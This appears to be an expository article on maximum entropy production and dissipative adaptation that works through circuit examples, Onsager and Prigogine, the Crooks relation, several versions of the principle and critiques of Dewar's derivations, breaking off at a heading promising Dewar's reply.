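# Maximum entropy production and dissipative adaptation: how well supported they are, and what they imply about advanced AI

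## The physics of entropy production in driven systems

Nonequilibrium thermodynamics is the study of systems through which energy or matter keeps flowing, such as a wire carrying a current, a planet's atmosphere or a living cell. One long-running question is whether physics favours whatever uses energy fastest. The answer might bear on artificial intelligence, because effective accelerationists, who favour faster AI development, cite physics of this kind as a basis for their view. Maximum entropy production (MEP) is the claim that a driven system takes the state or path that produces entropy fastest among those its constraints allow. Dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England, is that when a varied system is driven, the likely outcomes have a history of reliably absorbing and dissipating a lot of work.

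Both theories build on older physics, and a single resistor is enough to introduce most of the terms.

### A resistor at 300 kelvin

A resistor in a room at 300 K (about 27 °C) is connected across a 12-volt power supply and draws a current of 5 amperes. The supply does 60 joules of work on the resistor every second, or 60 watts. The supply is the drive, the outside source that does work on a system and keeps it from equilibrium. All 60 joules leave the resistor as heat, and this conversion of usable energy into heat is called dissipation. The room acts as a heat bath, meaning it is so large that the heat hardly changes its temperature. Good thermal contact with the room keeps the resistor very close to 300 K. The resistor is in a steady state because its current, voltage and temperature stay constant while energy passes through it.

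A steady state need not be an equilibrium. In *What is Nonequilibrium?*, Christian Maes (2025) compares an equilibrium system to a still lake and a driven steady state to a flowing river. Both may look unchanging from a distance, but a film of the river looks wrong when played backwards. A resistor connected to a power supply can be in a driven steady state, and it relaxes to equilibrium when the supply is disconnected.

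Energy is conserved throughout, but the supply permanently loses free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work. Sixty joules in a battery can lift a weight, but not after they have spread through a room at one temperature. The increase in entropy measures this loss. Microscopically, entropy grows with the number of atomic arrangements that would look the same from outside. In Rudolf Clausius's nineteenth-century definition, a heat bath at temperature T that receives heat Q gains entropy Q/T. The room therefore gains 60/300 = 0.2 joules per kelvin each second. The resistor's entropy stays constant in the steady state, so the whole arrangement produces entropy at a rate of 0.2 watts per kelvin (W/K).

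### What the second law leaves open

Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, apart from fluctuations too small to notice in everyday objects. So a resistor can use energy from a power supply to heat a room, but it cannot recharge the supply by cooling the room. The law requires that total entropy production not be negative on average, but it does not determine the rate.

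Doubling the resistance from 2.4 to 4.8 ohms while the supply holds the voltage at 12 volts reduces the dissipation to 30 watts and the entropy production rate to 0.1 W/K. If the supply holds the current at 5 amperes instead, the same change raises the rate to 0.4 W/K. The second law permits all of these values. Whether the rate rises or falls depends on the constraint, which is whatever stays fixed in the comparison (here, the voltage or the current), so any claim about the greatest or least entropy production needs its constraints spelled out.

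Clausius's entropy carries no information about time. Pachter, Yang and Dill (2023) point out in *The foundations of statistical physics* that it does not indicate how long two bodies at different temperatures take to reach the same temperature. A log can burn in an hour or rot over decades, and the second law allows either. MEP is an attempt to fill this gap. Dewar and Maritan (2011), who argue for the principle in *The second law, maximum entropy production and Liouville's theorem*, call it a codicil to the second law. In their account, the second law governs the direction of processes, and MEP "purports to predict their rates".

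### Flows, forces and Onsager's relations

Near equilibrium, physicists already had a theory of rates before anyone proposed MEP. It starts from a formula for the entropy production rate, σ, which Cuneo, Jakšić and colleagues (2026), in *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?*, give as the sum of each flow J times the force X that goes with it:

σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + …

For the resistor, the flow is the current, 5 amperes, and the force is the voltage divided by the temperature, 12/300 = 0.04 volts per kelvin. Their product is again 0.2 W/K. The linear regime is the range of conditions in which flows are proportional to forces, as in Ohm's law. This usually requires staying close to equilibrium, but Bruers notes in *Classification and discussion of macroscopic entropy production principles* that some systems still respond linearly to large forces.

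Flows also interfere with one another. When a cold lump of sugar dissolves in hot tea, to borrow an example from Claesson, in *Award ceremony speech*, the temperature difference moves molecules as well as heat. With two forces at work, the linear laws read:

J₁ = L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂

J₂ = L₂₁X₁ + L₂₂X₂

In a thermoelectric material, J₁ could be the electric current and J₂ the flow of heat. L₁₂ then measures how much current a temperature difference drives, and L₂₁ how much heat a voltage drives. The chemist Lars Onsager argued in *Reciprocal Relations in Irreversible Processes. I* (1931) that these two numbers must be equal, though they have no obvious connection, and that similar equalities hold for a wide class of coupled flows. These are Onsager's reciprocal relations, for which he received the 1968 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

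William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, conjectured the thermoelectric case in 1854, and good measurements supported his conjecture. But thermodynamics alone could not prove it. Onsager showed that requiring entropy production to be positive only limits how large the cross-terms can be together, so they can still be unequal. To prove they are equal, he also used microscopic reversibility. If one reversed the velocity of every molecule in an isolated system, the molecules would retrace their paths, so at equilibrium each kind of motion must happen as often as its reverse.

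Onsager's example is a substance that switches between three forms, A, B and C. Molecules could keep circulating from A to B to C and back to A while the amount of each form stayed constant, without breaking any law of thermodynamics. Reversibility rules this out, because the opposite circulation has to be just as common. Onsager extended the argument to flows of heat or charge by considering the small spontaneous fluctuations of a system at equilibrium. He assumed that, on average, these die away by the same linear laws as the flows an experimenter sets up. Together with reversibility, this assumption gives the equality L₁₂ = L₂₁. The equality fails in an external magnetic field or under the Coriolis forces of a rotating system, where reversing the molecules' velocities alone does not make them retrace their paths.

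### Prigogine's minimum

The chemist Ilya Prigogine used Onsager's relations to derive a theorem that seems to conflict with MEP. In the linear regime, under fixed forces, the steady state has the lowest entropy production rate of the states available to the system.

The proof is short for two forces. Fix the temperature difference X₂ across a thermoelectric bar, attach no wires, and let the voltage term X₁ adjust. Charge gathers at the ends of the bar until the voltage is large enough to stop the current, so the steady state is the one with J₁ = 0. Using L₁₂ = L₂₁, the entropy production rate is

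σ = L₁₁X₁² + 2L₁₂X₁X₂ + L₂₂X₂²

Its slope as X₁ varies is 2(L₁₁X₁ + L₁₂X₂) = 2J₁, so it is zero exactly where the current J₁ is zero. Because L₁₁ is positive, this point is a minimum.

Bruers works through a circuit with the same property: two resistors in series under a fixed voltage, with capacitors alongside to store charge. If the 2.4-ohm resistor consists of a 0.8-ohm piece and a 1.6-ohm piece, and the 12 volts start out evenly split between them, 7.5 amperes flow through the smaller piece and 3.75 through the larger. Together they dissipate 67.5 watts, producing entropy at 0.225 W/K. Because the currents differ, charge builds up at the junction and shifts voltage onto the larger piece, until the split is 4 volts and 8 volts and the same 5 amperes flow through both. The rate is then 0.2 W/K, the lowest for any split of the 12 volts.

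The theorem requires linear response with constant coefficients, Onsager's symmetry and fixed forces, and in the circuit it also requires nearly equal temperatures. If the 0.8-ohm piece is heated to 600 K without changing its resistance, entropy production is lowest with 6 volts on each piece, but the current must still match along the wire, so the real split stays at 4 and 8 volts. Bruers, Maes and Netočný, in *On the validity of entropy production principles for linear electrical circuits*, credit this objection to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who raised it in 1980. They also explain a 1975 counterexample by Rolf Landauer, in which the fluctuating variable changes sign when time runs backwards, as currents do but voltages do not. For such variables, the minimum principle can fail even close to equilibrium.

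Still, Prigogine's minimum theorem is solid where its conditions hold, and it makes a maximum principle surprising. In the two-piece circuit, putting all 12 volts across the smaller piece would produce 0.6 W/K, three times the steady rate, and the circuit moves away from that state. Bruers writes that it "really sounds paradoxical" to claim that both a minimum and a maximum principle apply near equilibrium. *Fact-checking Ziegler's maximum entropy production principle beyond the linear regime* (2013) likewise describes the various maximum principles as not fitting the physical intuition behind Prigogine's minimum.

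Part of the paradox disappears because the principles compare different things. Prigogine's theorem assumes Ohm's law and compares different states of the circuit. One of the maximum principles that Bruers and colleagues discuss fixes the voltages, compares possible currents, and derives Ohm's law. Farther from equilibrium, flows are no longer proportional to forces, and Prigogine's proof no longer applies. Bruers knows of no general principle, maximum or minimum, for this regime, which includes turbulent fluids and planetary climates, two of the subjects in which Dewar and Maritan see predictive successes for MEP.

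### The Crooks relation

Some exact results, known as fluctuation relations, hold arbitrarily far from equilibrium. They quantify how often small systems behave contrary to the second law. Cuneo and colleagues trace modern work on them to computer simulations of sheared fluids in the early 1990s, though the physicists Bochkov and Kuzovlev had published a related formula in 1977 that went largely unnoticed. The version most relevant here comes from the chemist Gavin Crooks's 1999 paper, *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*.

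His example is a gas in a cylinder whose walls conduct heat, with a piston that moves in at a set speed. A path is the complete record of what every molecule did during the compression. The reversed path is the same record played backwards, with all velocities flipped, while the piston moves out on the reversed schedule. The Crooks relation compares their probabilities, each taken from its own starting point:

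P(path) / P(reversed path) = exp(heat released / kT)

Here T is the temperature of the bath and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules, roughly the energy of one thermal jostle. (Crooks counts heat taken *from* the bath, so his own formula has a minus sign.)

The formula follows from splitting the process into many small steps, in which the piston moves a little and then the gas exchanges a little heat with the walls. In a heat-exchange step, a change that lowers the energy of the gas is more likely than its reverse by a factor of exp(energy lost / kT). This is the ordinary equilibrium rule, and the lost energy goes into the bath as heat. The piston's steps do work but release no heat, and they add no factor. Multiplying the factors for all the steps adds up the heats in the exponent. The argument requires a bath at constant temperature and random dynamics without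 memory, but it holds however hard or fast the piston pushes.

A path that releases 10 kT of heat is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. For a release of 1 kT the ratio is only 2.7, so a single molecule often goes backwards. The resistor releases about 1.4 × 10²² kT every second, and because the ratio grows exponentially with the heat released, nobody has seen a resistor cool a room and charge a battery. Crooks also derives a formula for total entropy production, which includes any change in the entropy of the gas itself. It implies that entropy production is never negative on average, as the second law requires, and it quantifies the exceptions. England's argument for dissipative adaptation starts from the Crooks relation, which compares a path with its own reverse and does not by itself determine which of two different outcomes is more likely.

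### The second law, MaxEnt and MEP

Three different ideas combine the words "maximum" and "entropy", and arguments about driven systems often conflate them. One is the second law, which Clausius expressed by saying that the entropy of the universe tends to a maximum. This describes the amount of entropy and does not specify how fast it grows.

Maximum entropy inference (MaxEnt), which Jaynes introduced in 1957, is a rule for reasoning with incomplete information. Among the probability distributions that fit what is known, it picks the one with the largest −Σ p ln p, a measure of uncertainty, so that the reasoner assumes as little as possible beyond the evidence. For a loaded die known only to average 4.5, the rule gives a six a probability of about 35% and a one about 5%. When the known quantity is a system's average energy, the rule yields the standard equilibrium distribution for a system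 in a heat bath, and changes in the maximised uncertainty then match changes in Clausius's entropy. Pachter and colleagues state that MaxEnt is a method of inference, not a law of physics. If an experiment contradicts the result, the modeller has to find a better model.

MEP is a prediction about the rate at which a driven system will produce entropy, which could be measured in watts per kelvin. *Jaynes' MaxEnt, Steady State Flow Systems and the Maximum Entropy Production Principle* (2009) traces it to work by Garth Paltridge some three decades earlier. In that form, a flow system with many degrees of freedom, under fixed flows or gradients, tends towards the steady state that produces the most entropy. Dewar and Maritan hope to derive MEP from MaxEnt, which is one reason the two are easy to confuse. *Fact-checking Ziegler's maximum entropy production principle beyond the linear regime* lists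 five different claims that go by the name MEP. One is about the laws that relate flows to forces, another is that a system's state moves towards the maximum over time, two are about which paths are probable, and the last treats MEP as an inference procedure like MaxEnt.

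## The case for maximum entropy production as a law of nature

The physicist Leonid Martyushev writes in *Maximum entropy production principle* (2021) that researchers in various fields proposed MEP repeatedly and independently in the mid-twentieth century, and that it proved extremely effective on many nonequilibrium problems. These researchers mostly proposed different principles, so their independent discoveries lend little support to any one of them. Four versions cover most of what defenders mean by MEP, and evidence for one does not automatically support the others.

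### Ziegler's principle

Hans Ziegler, a Swiss specialist in mechanics, published his version of the principle in the 1960s. It concerns the laws that connect forces to flows, such as Ohm's law. Martyushev and Seleznev (2013), in *The restrictions of the Maximum Entropy Production Principle*, state it roughly as follows. Suppose we know the forces X₁, X₂, … at a point in a material, and the function σ(J), which gives the entropy that any flows J₁, J₂, … would produce there. The real flows are the ones that make σ largest among those that satisfy σ(J) = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + ….

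Two resistors in parallel show how this works. Connect 2.4 ohms and 4.8 ohms, both at 300 K, across the 12-volt supply, and imagine knowing that a current J through a resistance R releases heat at the rate RJ², but not knowing Ohm's law. The heat released has to match the power supplied:

2.4J₁² + 4.8J₂² = 12J₁ + 12J₂

Many pairs of currents satisfy this equation. For instance, 3.33 amperes through each resistor would dissipate 80 watts. The pair that dissipates the most is 5 amperes and 2.5 amperes, which dissipates 90 watts and produces entropy at 0.3 W/K. These are the currents Ohm's law gives.

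For any number of flows, the maximisation leads to the formula

Xᵢ = (∂σ/∂Jᵢ) × σ / (J₁ ∂σ/∂J₁ + J₂ ∂σ/∂J₂ + …)

where ∂σ/∂Jᵢ is the rate at which entropy production rises as flow i alone increases. If σ is quadratic in the flows, the formula yields the linear laws together with Onsager's reciprocal relations. The symmetry follows almost trivially, because a quadratic function has a single coefficient for the product J₁J₂ and cannot encode two unequal cross-terms. Onsager needed microscopic reversibility to reach the same result. Ziegler replaced that argument with the assumption that σ alone determines the flows. With a fourth-degree σ, the formula gives nonlinear laws that Ziegler used for plastic and viscoelastic materials. Martyushev and Seleznev consider the principle proven in the linear regime and call it a working hypothesis beyond that.

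Ziegler's principle only supplies laws such as Ohm's law, so it does not conflict with Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production. Martyushev and Seleznev stress that once the equations are complete, the entropy production of the solutions can behave in any way.

### The steady-state principle

Climate scientists use the form of MEP that goes back to Garth Paltridge. They look for the steady state that maximizes the system's total entropy production, given a fixed outside supply such as sunlight.

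The atmosphere and oceans carry heat from the tropics to the poles. This transport produces entropy at a rate equal to the heat flow times (1/T_cold − 1/T_hot). The rate is zero if there is no flow or if the flow is strong enough to even out the temperatures, so it must peak somewhere in between. In the 1970s Paltridge found that this maximum gave a fair approximation to the Earth's real temperatures. *Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* (2023) says he stumbled on the result, and notes that in 2009 he conceded that maximum entropy production was "not of any immediate practical value in itself".

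A related claim is that when a system has more than one possible steady state, the one that produces entropy fastest is the most stable. For example, methane and oxygen can react slowly for a long time, but a spark switches the mixture irreversibly to a flame, which produces entropy much faster.

Ziegler's principle applies at each point separately, so it doesn't support maximising total entropy production. Martyushev and Seleznev suggest that Paltridge succeeded because flows in his model were nearly proportional to forces, in which case they expect the local and total maximum to coincide, but they say they have no final answer. The quantity being maximised also varies between studies. *On a necessary criterion for stability of steady solutions* (2014) notes that some work on crystal growth uses entropy production at the crystal's surface, while the atmospheric studies it discusses count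 only the energy that crosses the system's boundaries.

### Swenson's law

Rod Swenson proposed the law of maximum entropy production in the late 1980s and calls it the fourth law of thermodynamics. In *A grand unified theory for the unification of physics, life, information and cognition (mind)*, Swenson (2023) states that a system moving towards equilibrium takes the path, or combination of paths, that uses up a potential at the fastest rate the constraints allow. A potential is any difference that can drive a flow, such as the temperature difference between a hot plate and cool air. Han, Kataman-Kustwan and Bezryadin (2026) support the law in *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*. They distinguish it from the steady-state principle because it is meant to hold at every moment on the way to equilibrium, both near equilibrium and far from it.

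Swenson's main example is a thin layer of liquid heated from below. When the heating is gentle, molecular collisions carry heat upwards and the liquid stays still. Above a threshold, a parcel of warm liquid that happens to rise carries heat upwards faster than it loses heat to its surroundings, so it keeps rising. Cooler liquid sinks to replace it, and vast numbers of molecules begin to circulate together in regular cells. The flow of heat and the rate of entropy production both jump. This happens every time the heating passes the threshold.

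Swenson builds a general argument from this. He claims that systems take the path that produces entropy fastest, and that ordered flow produces entropy faster than disordered flow. He concludes that order can be expected to form whenever conditions allow.

The second premise is the weak one. Swenson derives it from the second law, which requires an ordered system to export enough entropy to make up for its own order. But that requirement only sets a minimum on total entropy production, and an ordered system could meet it while producing entropy more slowly than a disordered one. Experiments show that convection transports heat faster than conduction, but whether ordered systems in general produce entropy faster is a separate empirical question. Swenson also argues that convection falsifies Ludwig Boltzmann's statistical account of the second law, under which order is immensely improbable,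 but Boltzmann's argument was about a gas in a closed box. *Entropy production selects nonequilibrium states in multistable systems* (Endres, 2017) explains that order can arise in an open system as long as the entropy of the surroundings rises enough.

### Lotka's maximum power principle

The oldest version comes from biology. In 1922 Alfred Lotka, a mathematician and physical chemist, argued that, within the system's constraints, natural selection "tends to make the energy flux through the system a maximum". By energy flux he meant the rate at which living things absorb and dissipate available energy. Bettencourt lays out the reasoning in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*. Organisms need available energy from their environment, and those that harvest more can sustain greater numbers and more mass, so selection favours them.

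Bettencourt writes that the idea "must be true because it follows from the laws of physics". Lotka was more careful, limiting the claim to situations where usable matter and energy remain unexploited. Where energy is scarce, he thought the more economical organism has the advantage. He also warned against concluding directly that evolution maximises energy flux, since selection can only act on the variants that other processes generate.

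In 1955 the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton changed the quantity being maximized to useful power. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, explain the reasoning with a pulley on which a descending basket of rocks lifts a basket of coal. If the rocks are much heavier than the coal, the coal rises quickly, but each load is small. If the weights are almost equal, the load is large but rises very slowly. Useful power peaks in between, at about half the ideal efficiency according to Odum and Pinkerton.

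The 12-volt supply behaves similarly if it has an internal resistance of 2.4 ohms. In a short circuit it drives 5 amperes, and all 60 watts turn to heat with no useful work done. A motor that takes up half the voltage reduces the current to 2.5 amperes. The supply then delivers 30 watts, of which the motor gets 15, the most that any load can get. Even if all the motor's work later becomes heat in the room, the motor circuit produces entropy at only 0.1 W/K, compared with 0.2 W/K for the short circuit. So a system at maximum power can be far from maximum entropy production. Hall and McWhirter accept this difference and hold that selection raises entropy production only incidentally. Enrico Sciubba's *What did Lotka really say?* likewise concludes that Lotka's principle fits into Ziegler's only under stringent extra conditions.

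Odum sometimes said that his principle was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to test directly. Charles Hall and two colleagues tried to test it by measuring photosynthesis and respiration in the Luquillo forest in Puerto Rico. As they had predicted, net photosynthesis peaked at an intermediate elevation. But they compared sites with different temperatures and cloud cover, whereas Lotka's and Odum's claim is about which organisms or ecosystems prevail under the same conditions.

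### How the versions differ

| Version | What is greatest | Options compared | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler | Entropy production at each point | Flows that satisfy σ = J₁X₁ + J₂X₂ + … | The forces and the function σ(J) |
| Steady-state principle | Total entropy production of the system | Steady states | The outside supply or outside temperatures |
| Swenson | The rate at which a potential is used up | Paths open at each moment | Whatever limits the available paths |
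| Lotka and Odum | Energy flux (Lotka) or useful power (Odum) | Competing organisms or systems | The supply of energy and materials |

The circuit from Prigogine's theorem, with 0.8-ohm and 1.6-ohm pieces in series, shows how these versions differ. Ziegler's principle gives the correct current through each piece. The steady-state principle adds nothing, because the circuit has only one steady state. Swenson's law is harder to reconcile with the circuit, since entropy production falls from 0.225 to 0.2 W/K as the circuit settles. A defender can answer that the build-up of charge at the junction left no path that would produce entropy faster. That may be right, but then much of the law's content lies in the phrase "given the constraints".

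### One rule for crystals, ecosystems and life

Proponents of the broader versions hope that a single rule explains why order appears in so many places. Martyushev and Seleznev generalise Ziegler's principle for this purpose. In their formulation, a system's response to a given cause maximises local entropy production at each level of its organisation, whether the system is a crystal, a population or an economy.

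Crystals provide some of the best evidence. A growing crystal can switch abruptly from one shape to another, for example from a regular polyhedron to a branching dendrite. *The Significance of the Entropic Measure of Time in Natural Sciences* (Martyushev, 2025) reports that at such transitions the shape with the highest entropy production is the most likely to appear. It reports similar results for vapour bubbles in boiling liquids and for the finger-like patterns that form when one fluid pushes another through a narrow gap. In these cases more than one form is possible under the same conditions, and the principle can be used to predict which is most likely to appear.

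Evidence from living things is weaker. *Survival of the Likeliest?* (2007) notes that a pond full of plankton absorbs more sunlight, and so produces more entropy, than a sterile pool, and that entropy production also rises when grassland turns into forest. Ordinary Darwinian competition could explain both facts, and the article raises the possibility that natural selection might override a tendency towards MEP. Some cells do seem to keep their entropy production low. According to *How and why kinetics, thermodynamics, and chemistry induce the logic of biological evolution* (2017), cells that build their components from glucose produce only slightly more entropy than the second law requires.

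Martyushev sees cancer as a promising case. He cites estimates that a malignant cell produces entropy at about 10⁻¹⁶ W/K, roughly twice the rate of a normal cell, and suggests that this makes tumour growth the more stable outcome. He acknowledges that biologists have hardly tested MEP on growth, partly because an organism's development is largely programmed and offers few alternatives to compare.

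*Maximum Entropy Production Principle of Thermodynamics for the Birth and Evolution of Life* (Sawada, Daigaku and Toma, 2025) makes the most ambitious claim, that MEP governs both the origin of life and its later evolution as long as conditions stay far from equilibrium. In this view, when several structures are possible, the one that produces the most entropy should be the stable one.

For life's origin they model a pool of nucleic-acid chains, the family of molecules that includes RNA. The chains form a ring in which one neighbour helps each chain copy itself into a double strand, and the other neighbour helps the double strand come apart. Single chains and double strands also decay. Copying takes off if the starting concentration is more than about 1.5 times a critical value, which for identical chains is

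X* = 1/√(τ₁τ₂pq)

Here τ₁ and τ₂ are the lifetimes of the single chains and double strands, and p and q are the rates of copying and separation. If both kinds of molecule last twice as long, the threshold concentration halves. Above the threshold, the chains multiply rapidly, and entropy production grows in proportion to the number of new chains.

The model describes how replication could begin, but it gives little support to MEP. The growth follows from the assumed reaction rates and a plentiful supply of building blocks. Nothing in the equations selects for entropy production, so the model shows that replicators produce a lot of entropy, but not whether they arose because of it.

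A 1983 simulation by Shimizu and Sawada comes closer to a test. It follows two reacting and diffusing chemicals that can form patterns with different numbers of peaks under the same conditions. The five-peak pattern produced the most entropy and was the most stable against random disturbances. Sawada and colleagues take this as support for the idea that MEP shapes multicellular bodies, although the simulation contains no cells.

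Some proponents extend the account to human history through "external entropy production", meaning entropy that organisms produce outside their bodies with fire, tools and factories. Sawada and Toma (2026), in *External Entropy Production and Human Evolution Toward Multi-Body Life*, go further, claiming that nature selected the evolution of the brain to increase external entropy production. The evidence is the enormous growth in human energy use, which fits their hypothesis but also fits the explanation that people use energy because it is useful to them.

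Dormant organisms look like exceptions to MEP. Tardigrades can survive with almost no metabolism, and lotus seeds believed to be 2,000 years old have sprouted and bloomed. Sawada and colleagues respond that these organisms are no longer far from equilibrium, so MEP does not require them to produce much entropy. But they define "far from equilibrium" as a condition in which a dissipative structure (an ordered pattern that a flow of energy maintains) is stable. With stability built into the definition, a dormant seed cannot count against the principle.

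### Counterexamples and tests

Defenders often answer a counterexample by arguing that it lies outside the principle's domain. Martyushev and Seleznev, who give the fullest version of this reply, say that Ziegler's principle requires each small region to be close to internal equilibrium, which rules out shock waves, and each set of forces to correspond to one set of flows. They also restrict the principle to "complex" processes, in which the flows influence one another, and exclude "compound" ones, whose entropy productions simply add up. They classify several published counterexamples, which are small networks of chemical reactions, as compound.

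This exclusion is mathematically justified for Ziegler's own principle. Suppose two independent processes produce entropy at rates aJ₁² and bJ₂⁴. Ziegler's formula, applied to the sum, makes the force on the first process depend on the flow in the second, although neither affects the other. The principle therefore has to be applied to each process separately. The problem doesn't arise for the parallel resistors because both of their terms are quadratic. Anyone who knows σ can check in advance whether it splits into separate terms for independent processes.

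The scope of the generalised principle is harder to define. Martyushev and Seleznev tie complexity to emergence, the appearance of properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from the parts. They exclude the chemical networks because the properties of the individual reactions fully determine how the whole behaves. This excludes the systems that allow the most rigorous tests of the principle. Defenders also apply this rule inconsistently. Sawada and colleagues count Endres's exactly solvable chemical model and the 1983 simulation as support for MEP, though both are small reaction systems with known rates.

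The choice of constraint can also protect the principle from counterexamples. In a pipe with a fixed flow of water, turbulence requires more pressure than smooth flow and so dissipates more. At a fixed pressure, turbulence lets less water through and dissipates less, an apparent counterexample. Martyushev and Seleznev reply that the flows compared should have the same kinetic energy, and that the two states at fixed pressure then produce equal entropy. That may be reasonable, but a test is fair only if the experimenter chooses the comparison before seeing the result.

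Critics also argue that an extra principle is unnecessary where the equations of motion are already known. Martyushev and Seleznev answer that mechanics has gained a great deal from principles such as least action, even though Newton's laws already described the same motions. Martyushev (2007), in *Do Nonequilibrium Processes Have Features in Common?*, makes a similar comparison with Fermat's principle, which Fermat used to work out how light refracts, and maintains that a principle of this kind cannot be proved. But least action demonstrably gives the same motions as Newton's laws, so for the comparison with least action to hold, MEP would have to match the known equations just as reliably across its stated domain.

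In his 2025 paper, Martyushev supports MEP in a different way, by using the entropy a system produces, instead of a clock, to measure how long it lasts. The system that produces the most entropy then lasts longest by definition. He accepts that this makes MEP a tautology and finds the result remarkable. But a tautology cannot predict which of two crystal shapes will appear in a laboratory experiment timed with a clock.

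Martyushev and Seleznev want the principle to be refutable, and they reject the view that MEP is only a statistical procedure for making predictions from incomplete information. They propose measuring entropy production when a complex system switches between states. They would consider the generalised principle disproved if the most probable new state had the minimum entropy production. This standard is lenient, because a maximum principle should also fail if the most probable state has an intermediate entropy production.

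A stricter test would need several possible outcomes under the same constraints because, as Martyushev notes, a rise in entropy production alone is not evidence for or against MEP. Han and colleagues add that the principle must specify which entropy production is maximized. In the circuit with internal resistance, the load dissipates most when it takes half the voltage, but the whole circuit dissipates most when the load takes none. They experimented on electrical circuits because they could measure entropy production precisely and calculate its maximum beforehand. Nobody can do either for the origin of life, or say how much entropy the early Earth would have produced if some other chemistry had developed.

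## The case for maximum entropy production as a method of inference

Some defenders treat MEP as a way to predict what a driven system will do when little is known about it, rather than as a law of nature. A scientist lists what is known, such as the sunlight reaching a planet and the conservation of energy, and predicts the steady state that has the highest entropy production rate among those that fit the list. The justification is meant to come from MaxEnt, Jaynes's rule for choosing the probabilities that assume the least beyond the evidence. In 2003 and 2005, Roderick Dewar, who studies plants and ecosystems, made the best-known attempts to derive MEP from MaxEnt, partly to explain Paltridge's results for the climate.

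### Dewar's derivation of 2003

At equilibrium, MaxEnt assigns probabilities to a system's possible microscopic states. A driven system has flows, which take time, so Dewar's *Information theory explanation of the fluctuation theorem, maximum entropy production* (2003) assigns probabilities to whole microscopic paths over a period τ. Dewar chose the probabilities that maximise −Σ p ln p, summed over all the paths. This quantity is roughly the logarithm of the number of paths with a non-negligible probability, so the procedure favours behaviour that can come about in the most ways.

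Dewar trusts the procedure because large-scale behaviour is reproducible. Experimenters can set the same temperature difference twice, but they cannot put every atom back in the same place. If the same heat flow results each time, it does not depend on the atomic details, so a prediction can leave them out.

The derivation first holds two things fixed: the average energy and matter at each point at the start, and the average flows across the system's boundary during the period. MaxEnt then gives each path a weight that depends exponentially on these quantities. Because energy and matter are conserved, Dewar can rewrite the weight in terms of the flows inside the system. A term for the boundary flows remains, and he sets it to zero on the grounds that the interior flows already carry the same information. The result is

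P(path) ∝ exp(end-point terms + τσ/2k)

where σ is the path's average entropy production rate and k is Boltzmann's constant. The end-point terms depend only on the energy and matter present at the start and finish. Running a path backwards changes the sign of σ and leaves the end-point terms alone, so a path is exp(τσ/k) times as likely as its reverse. This has the same form as the Crooks relation.

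The formula gives more weight to paths that produce more entropy, but this isn't enough to establish MEP, because a kind of behaviour with a low weight per path can still be the most likely if enough paths lead to it. Dewar therefore needed another step. Because the flows aren't known in advance, he let them vary and maximised again, keeping only the real constraints, such as the outside supply and the steady state.

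Dewar then makes two more approximations. He ignores fluctuations, treating every path that matters as if it had the average entropy production, so the quantity to maximise becomes the logarithm of W, the number of such paths. He also assumes that W increases with entropy production. If it does, the behaviour with the most paths is also the one that produces entropy fastest, as MEP states.

### Errors in the proofs

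A simple model shows what is wrong with the assumption about W. Bruers devised it, and Grinstein and Linsker simplified it in *Comments on a derivation and application of the "maximum entropy production" principle* (2007). Charge moves one unit to the right or left at each time step. Over 100 time steps, the flow F is the number of moves to the right minus the number to the left, divided by 100. As F rises from 0, entropy production rises but the number of possible paths falls. About 10²⁹ paths have fifty moves each way (F = 0), and only 1.7 × 10¹³ have ninety to the right (F = 0.8). Maximising W therefore favours the lowest entropy production the constraints allow. In *A discussion on maximum entropy production and information theory* (2007), Bruers argued that, with the proper assumption, Dewar's 2003 argument predicts minimum entropy production.

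By then Dewar had a new proof. Dewar (2005), in *Maximum entropy production and the fluctuation theorem*, described the earlier argument as "less rigorous" and started again from a fluctuation relation. For a single flow with average F, the relation compares the probability of a flow f with that of the opposite flow:

p(f) / p(−f) = exp(2λf)

Here λ is a number that MaxEnt assigns to the constraint on the flow, and it acts as the force. Near its peak, p(f) resembles a bell curve centred on F. If A is one divided by the curve's variance, the bell curve gives a ratio of exp(2AFf). Setting the two ratios equal gives λ = AF. For several flows, Dewar used the corresponding equation to argue that the forces point in the direction where dissipation rises fastest. This is equivalent to Ziegler's principle, and MEP follows from it.

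Grinstein and Linsker found the error in this step. The bell curve is a good approximation only near F, but the argument also uses it at −f. Both f and −f can be near F only if F is close to zero, that is, near equilibrium. In the model with 100 ticks, the exact force per step is half the logarithm of the odds of moving right. At F = 0.1, the exact force is 0.100 and Dewar's equation gives 0.101. At F = 0.8, where the odds are nine to one, the exact force is 1.10 and Dewar's equation gives 2.22.

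The proof therefore works at most in the linear regime, where Onsager had already derived the laws that relate flows to forces. The turbulent atmosphere that Dewar hoped to explain is outside that regime. Bruers had noticed in 2006 that the proof was limited in this way, but did not find the mistake.

The failure of a proof does not show that MEP is false, and Grinstein and Linsker left open whether some form of it holds far from equilibrium. *Fact-checking Ziegler's maximum entropy production principle beyond the linear regime* is more damaging to Ziegler's version, because it presents a model with only three states that violates the principle outside the linear regime. No proof of that version can therefore cover every driven system.

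Paquette (2010), in *Comment on an information theoretic approach*, objected to the path probabilities themselves. Dewar's constraints make any two paths equally likely if they have the same starting conditions and average flows. Paquette applied this to a Brownian particle, a speck jostled by the molecules of a fluid. Suppose the speck is at rest at the start and end of a short period. In between, it might drift gently, or speed up violently and stop again. Its net energy gain is zero in both cases, so Dewar's method gives the two paths equal probability.

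In the standard theory of Brownian motion, molecules must kick the speck much harder to produce the violent path, and the path's probability falls exponentially with the square of its top speed. If a gentle path has a relative weight of 1/e, one with twice the top speed has a weight of 1/e⁴, about a twentieth as large. The same problem arises when a constant force drives the speck. Adding a constraint on the strength of the kicks could correct the probabilities, but choosing that constraint requires knowing how the fluid acts on the speck. Paquette knew of no general principle for choosing constraints far from equilibrium.

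### Dewar's reply

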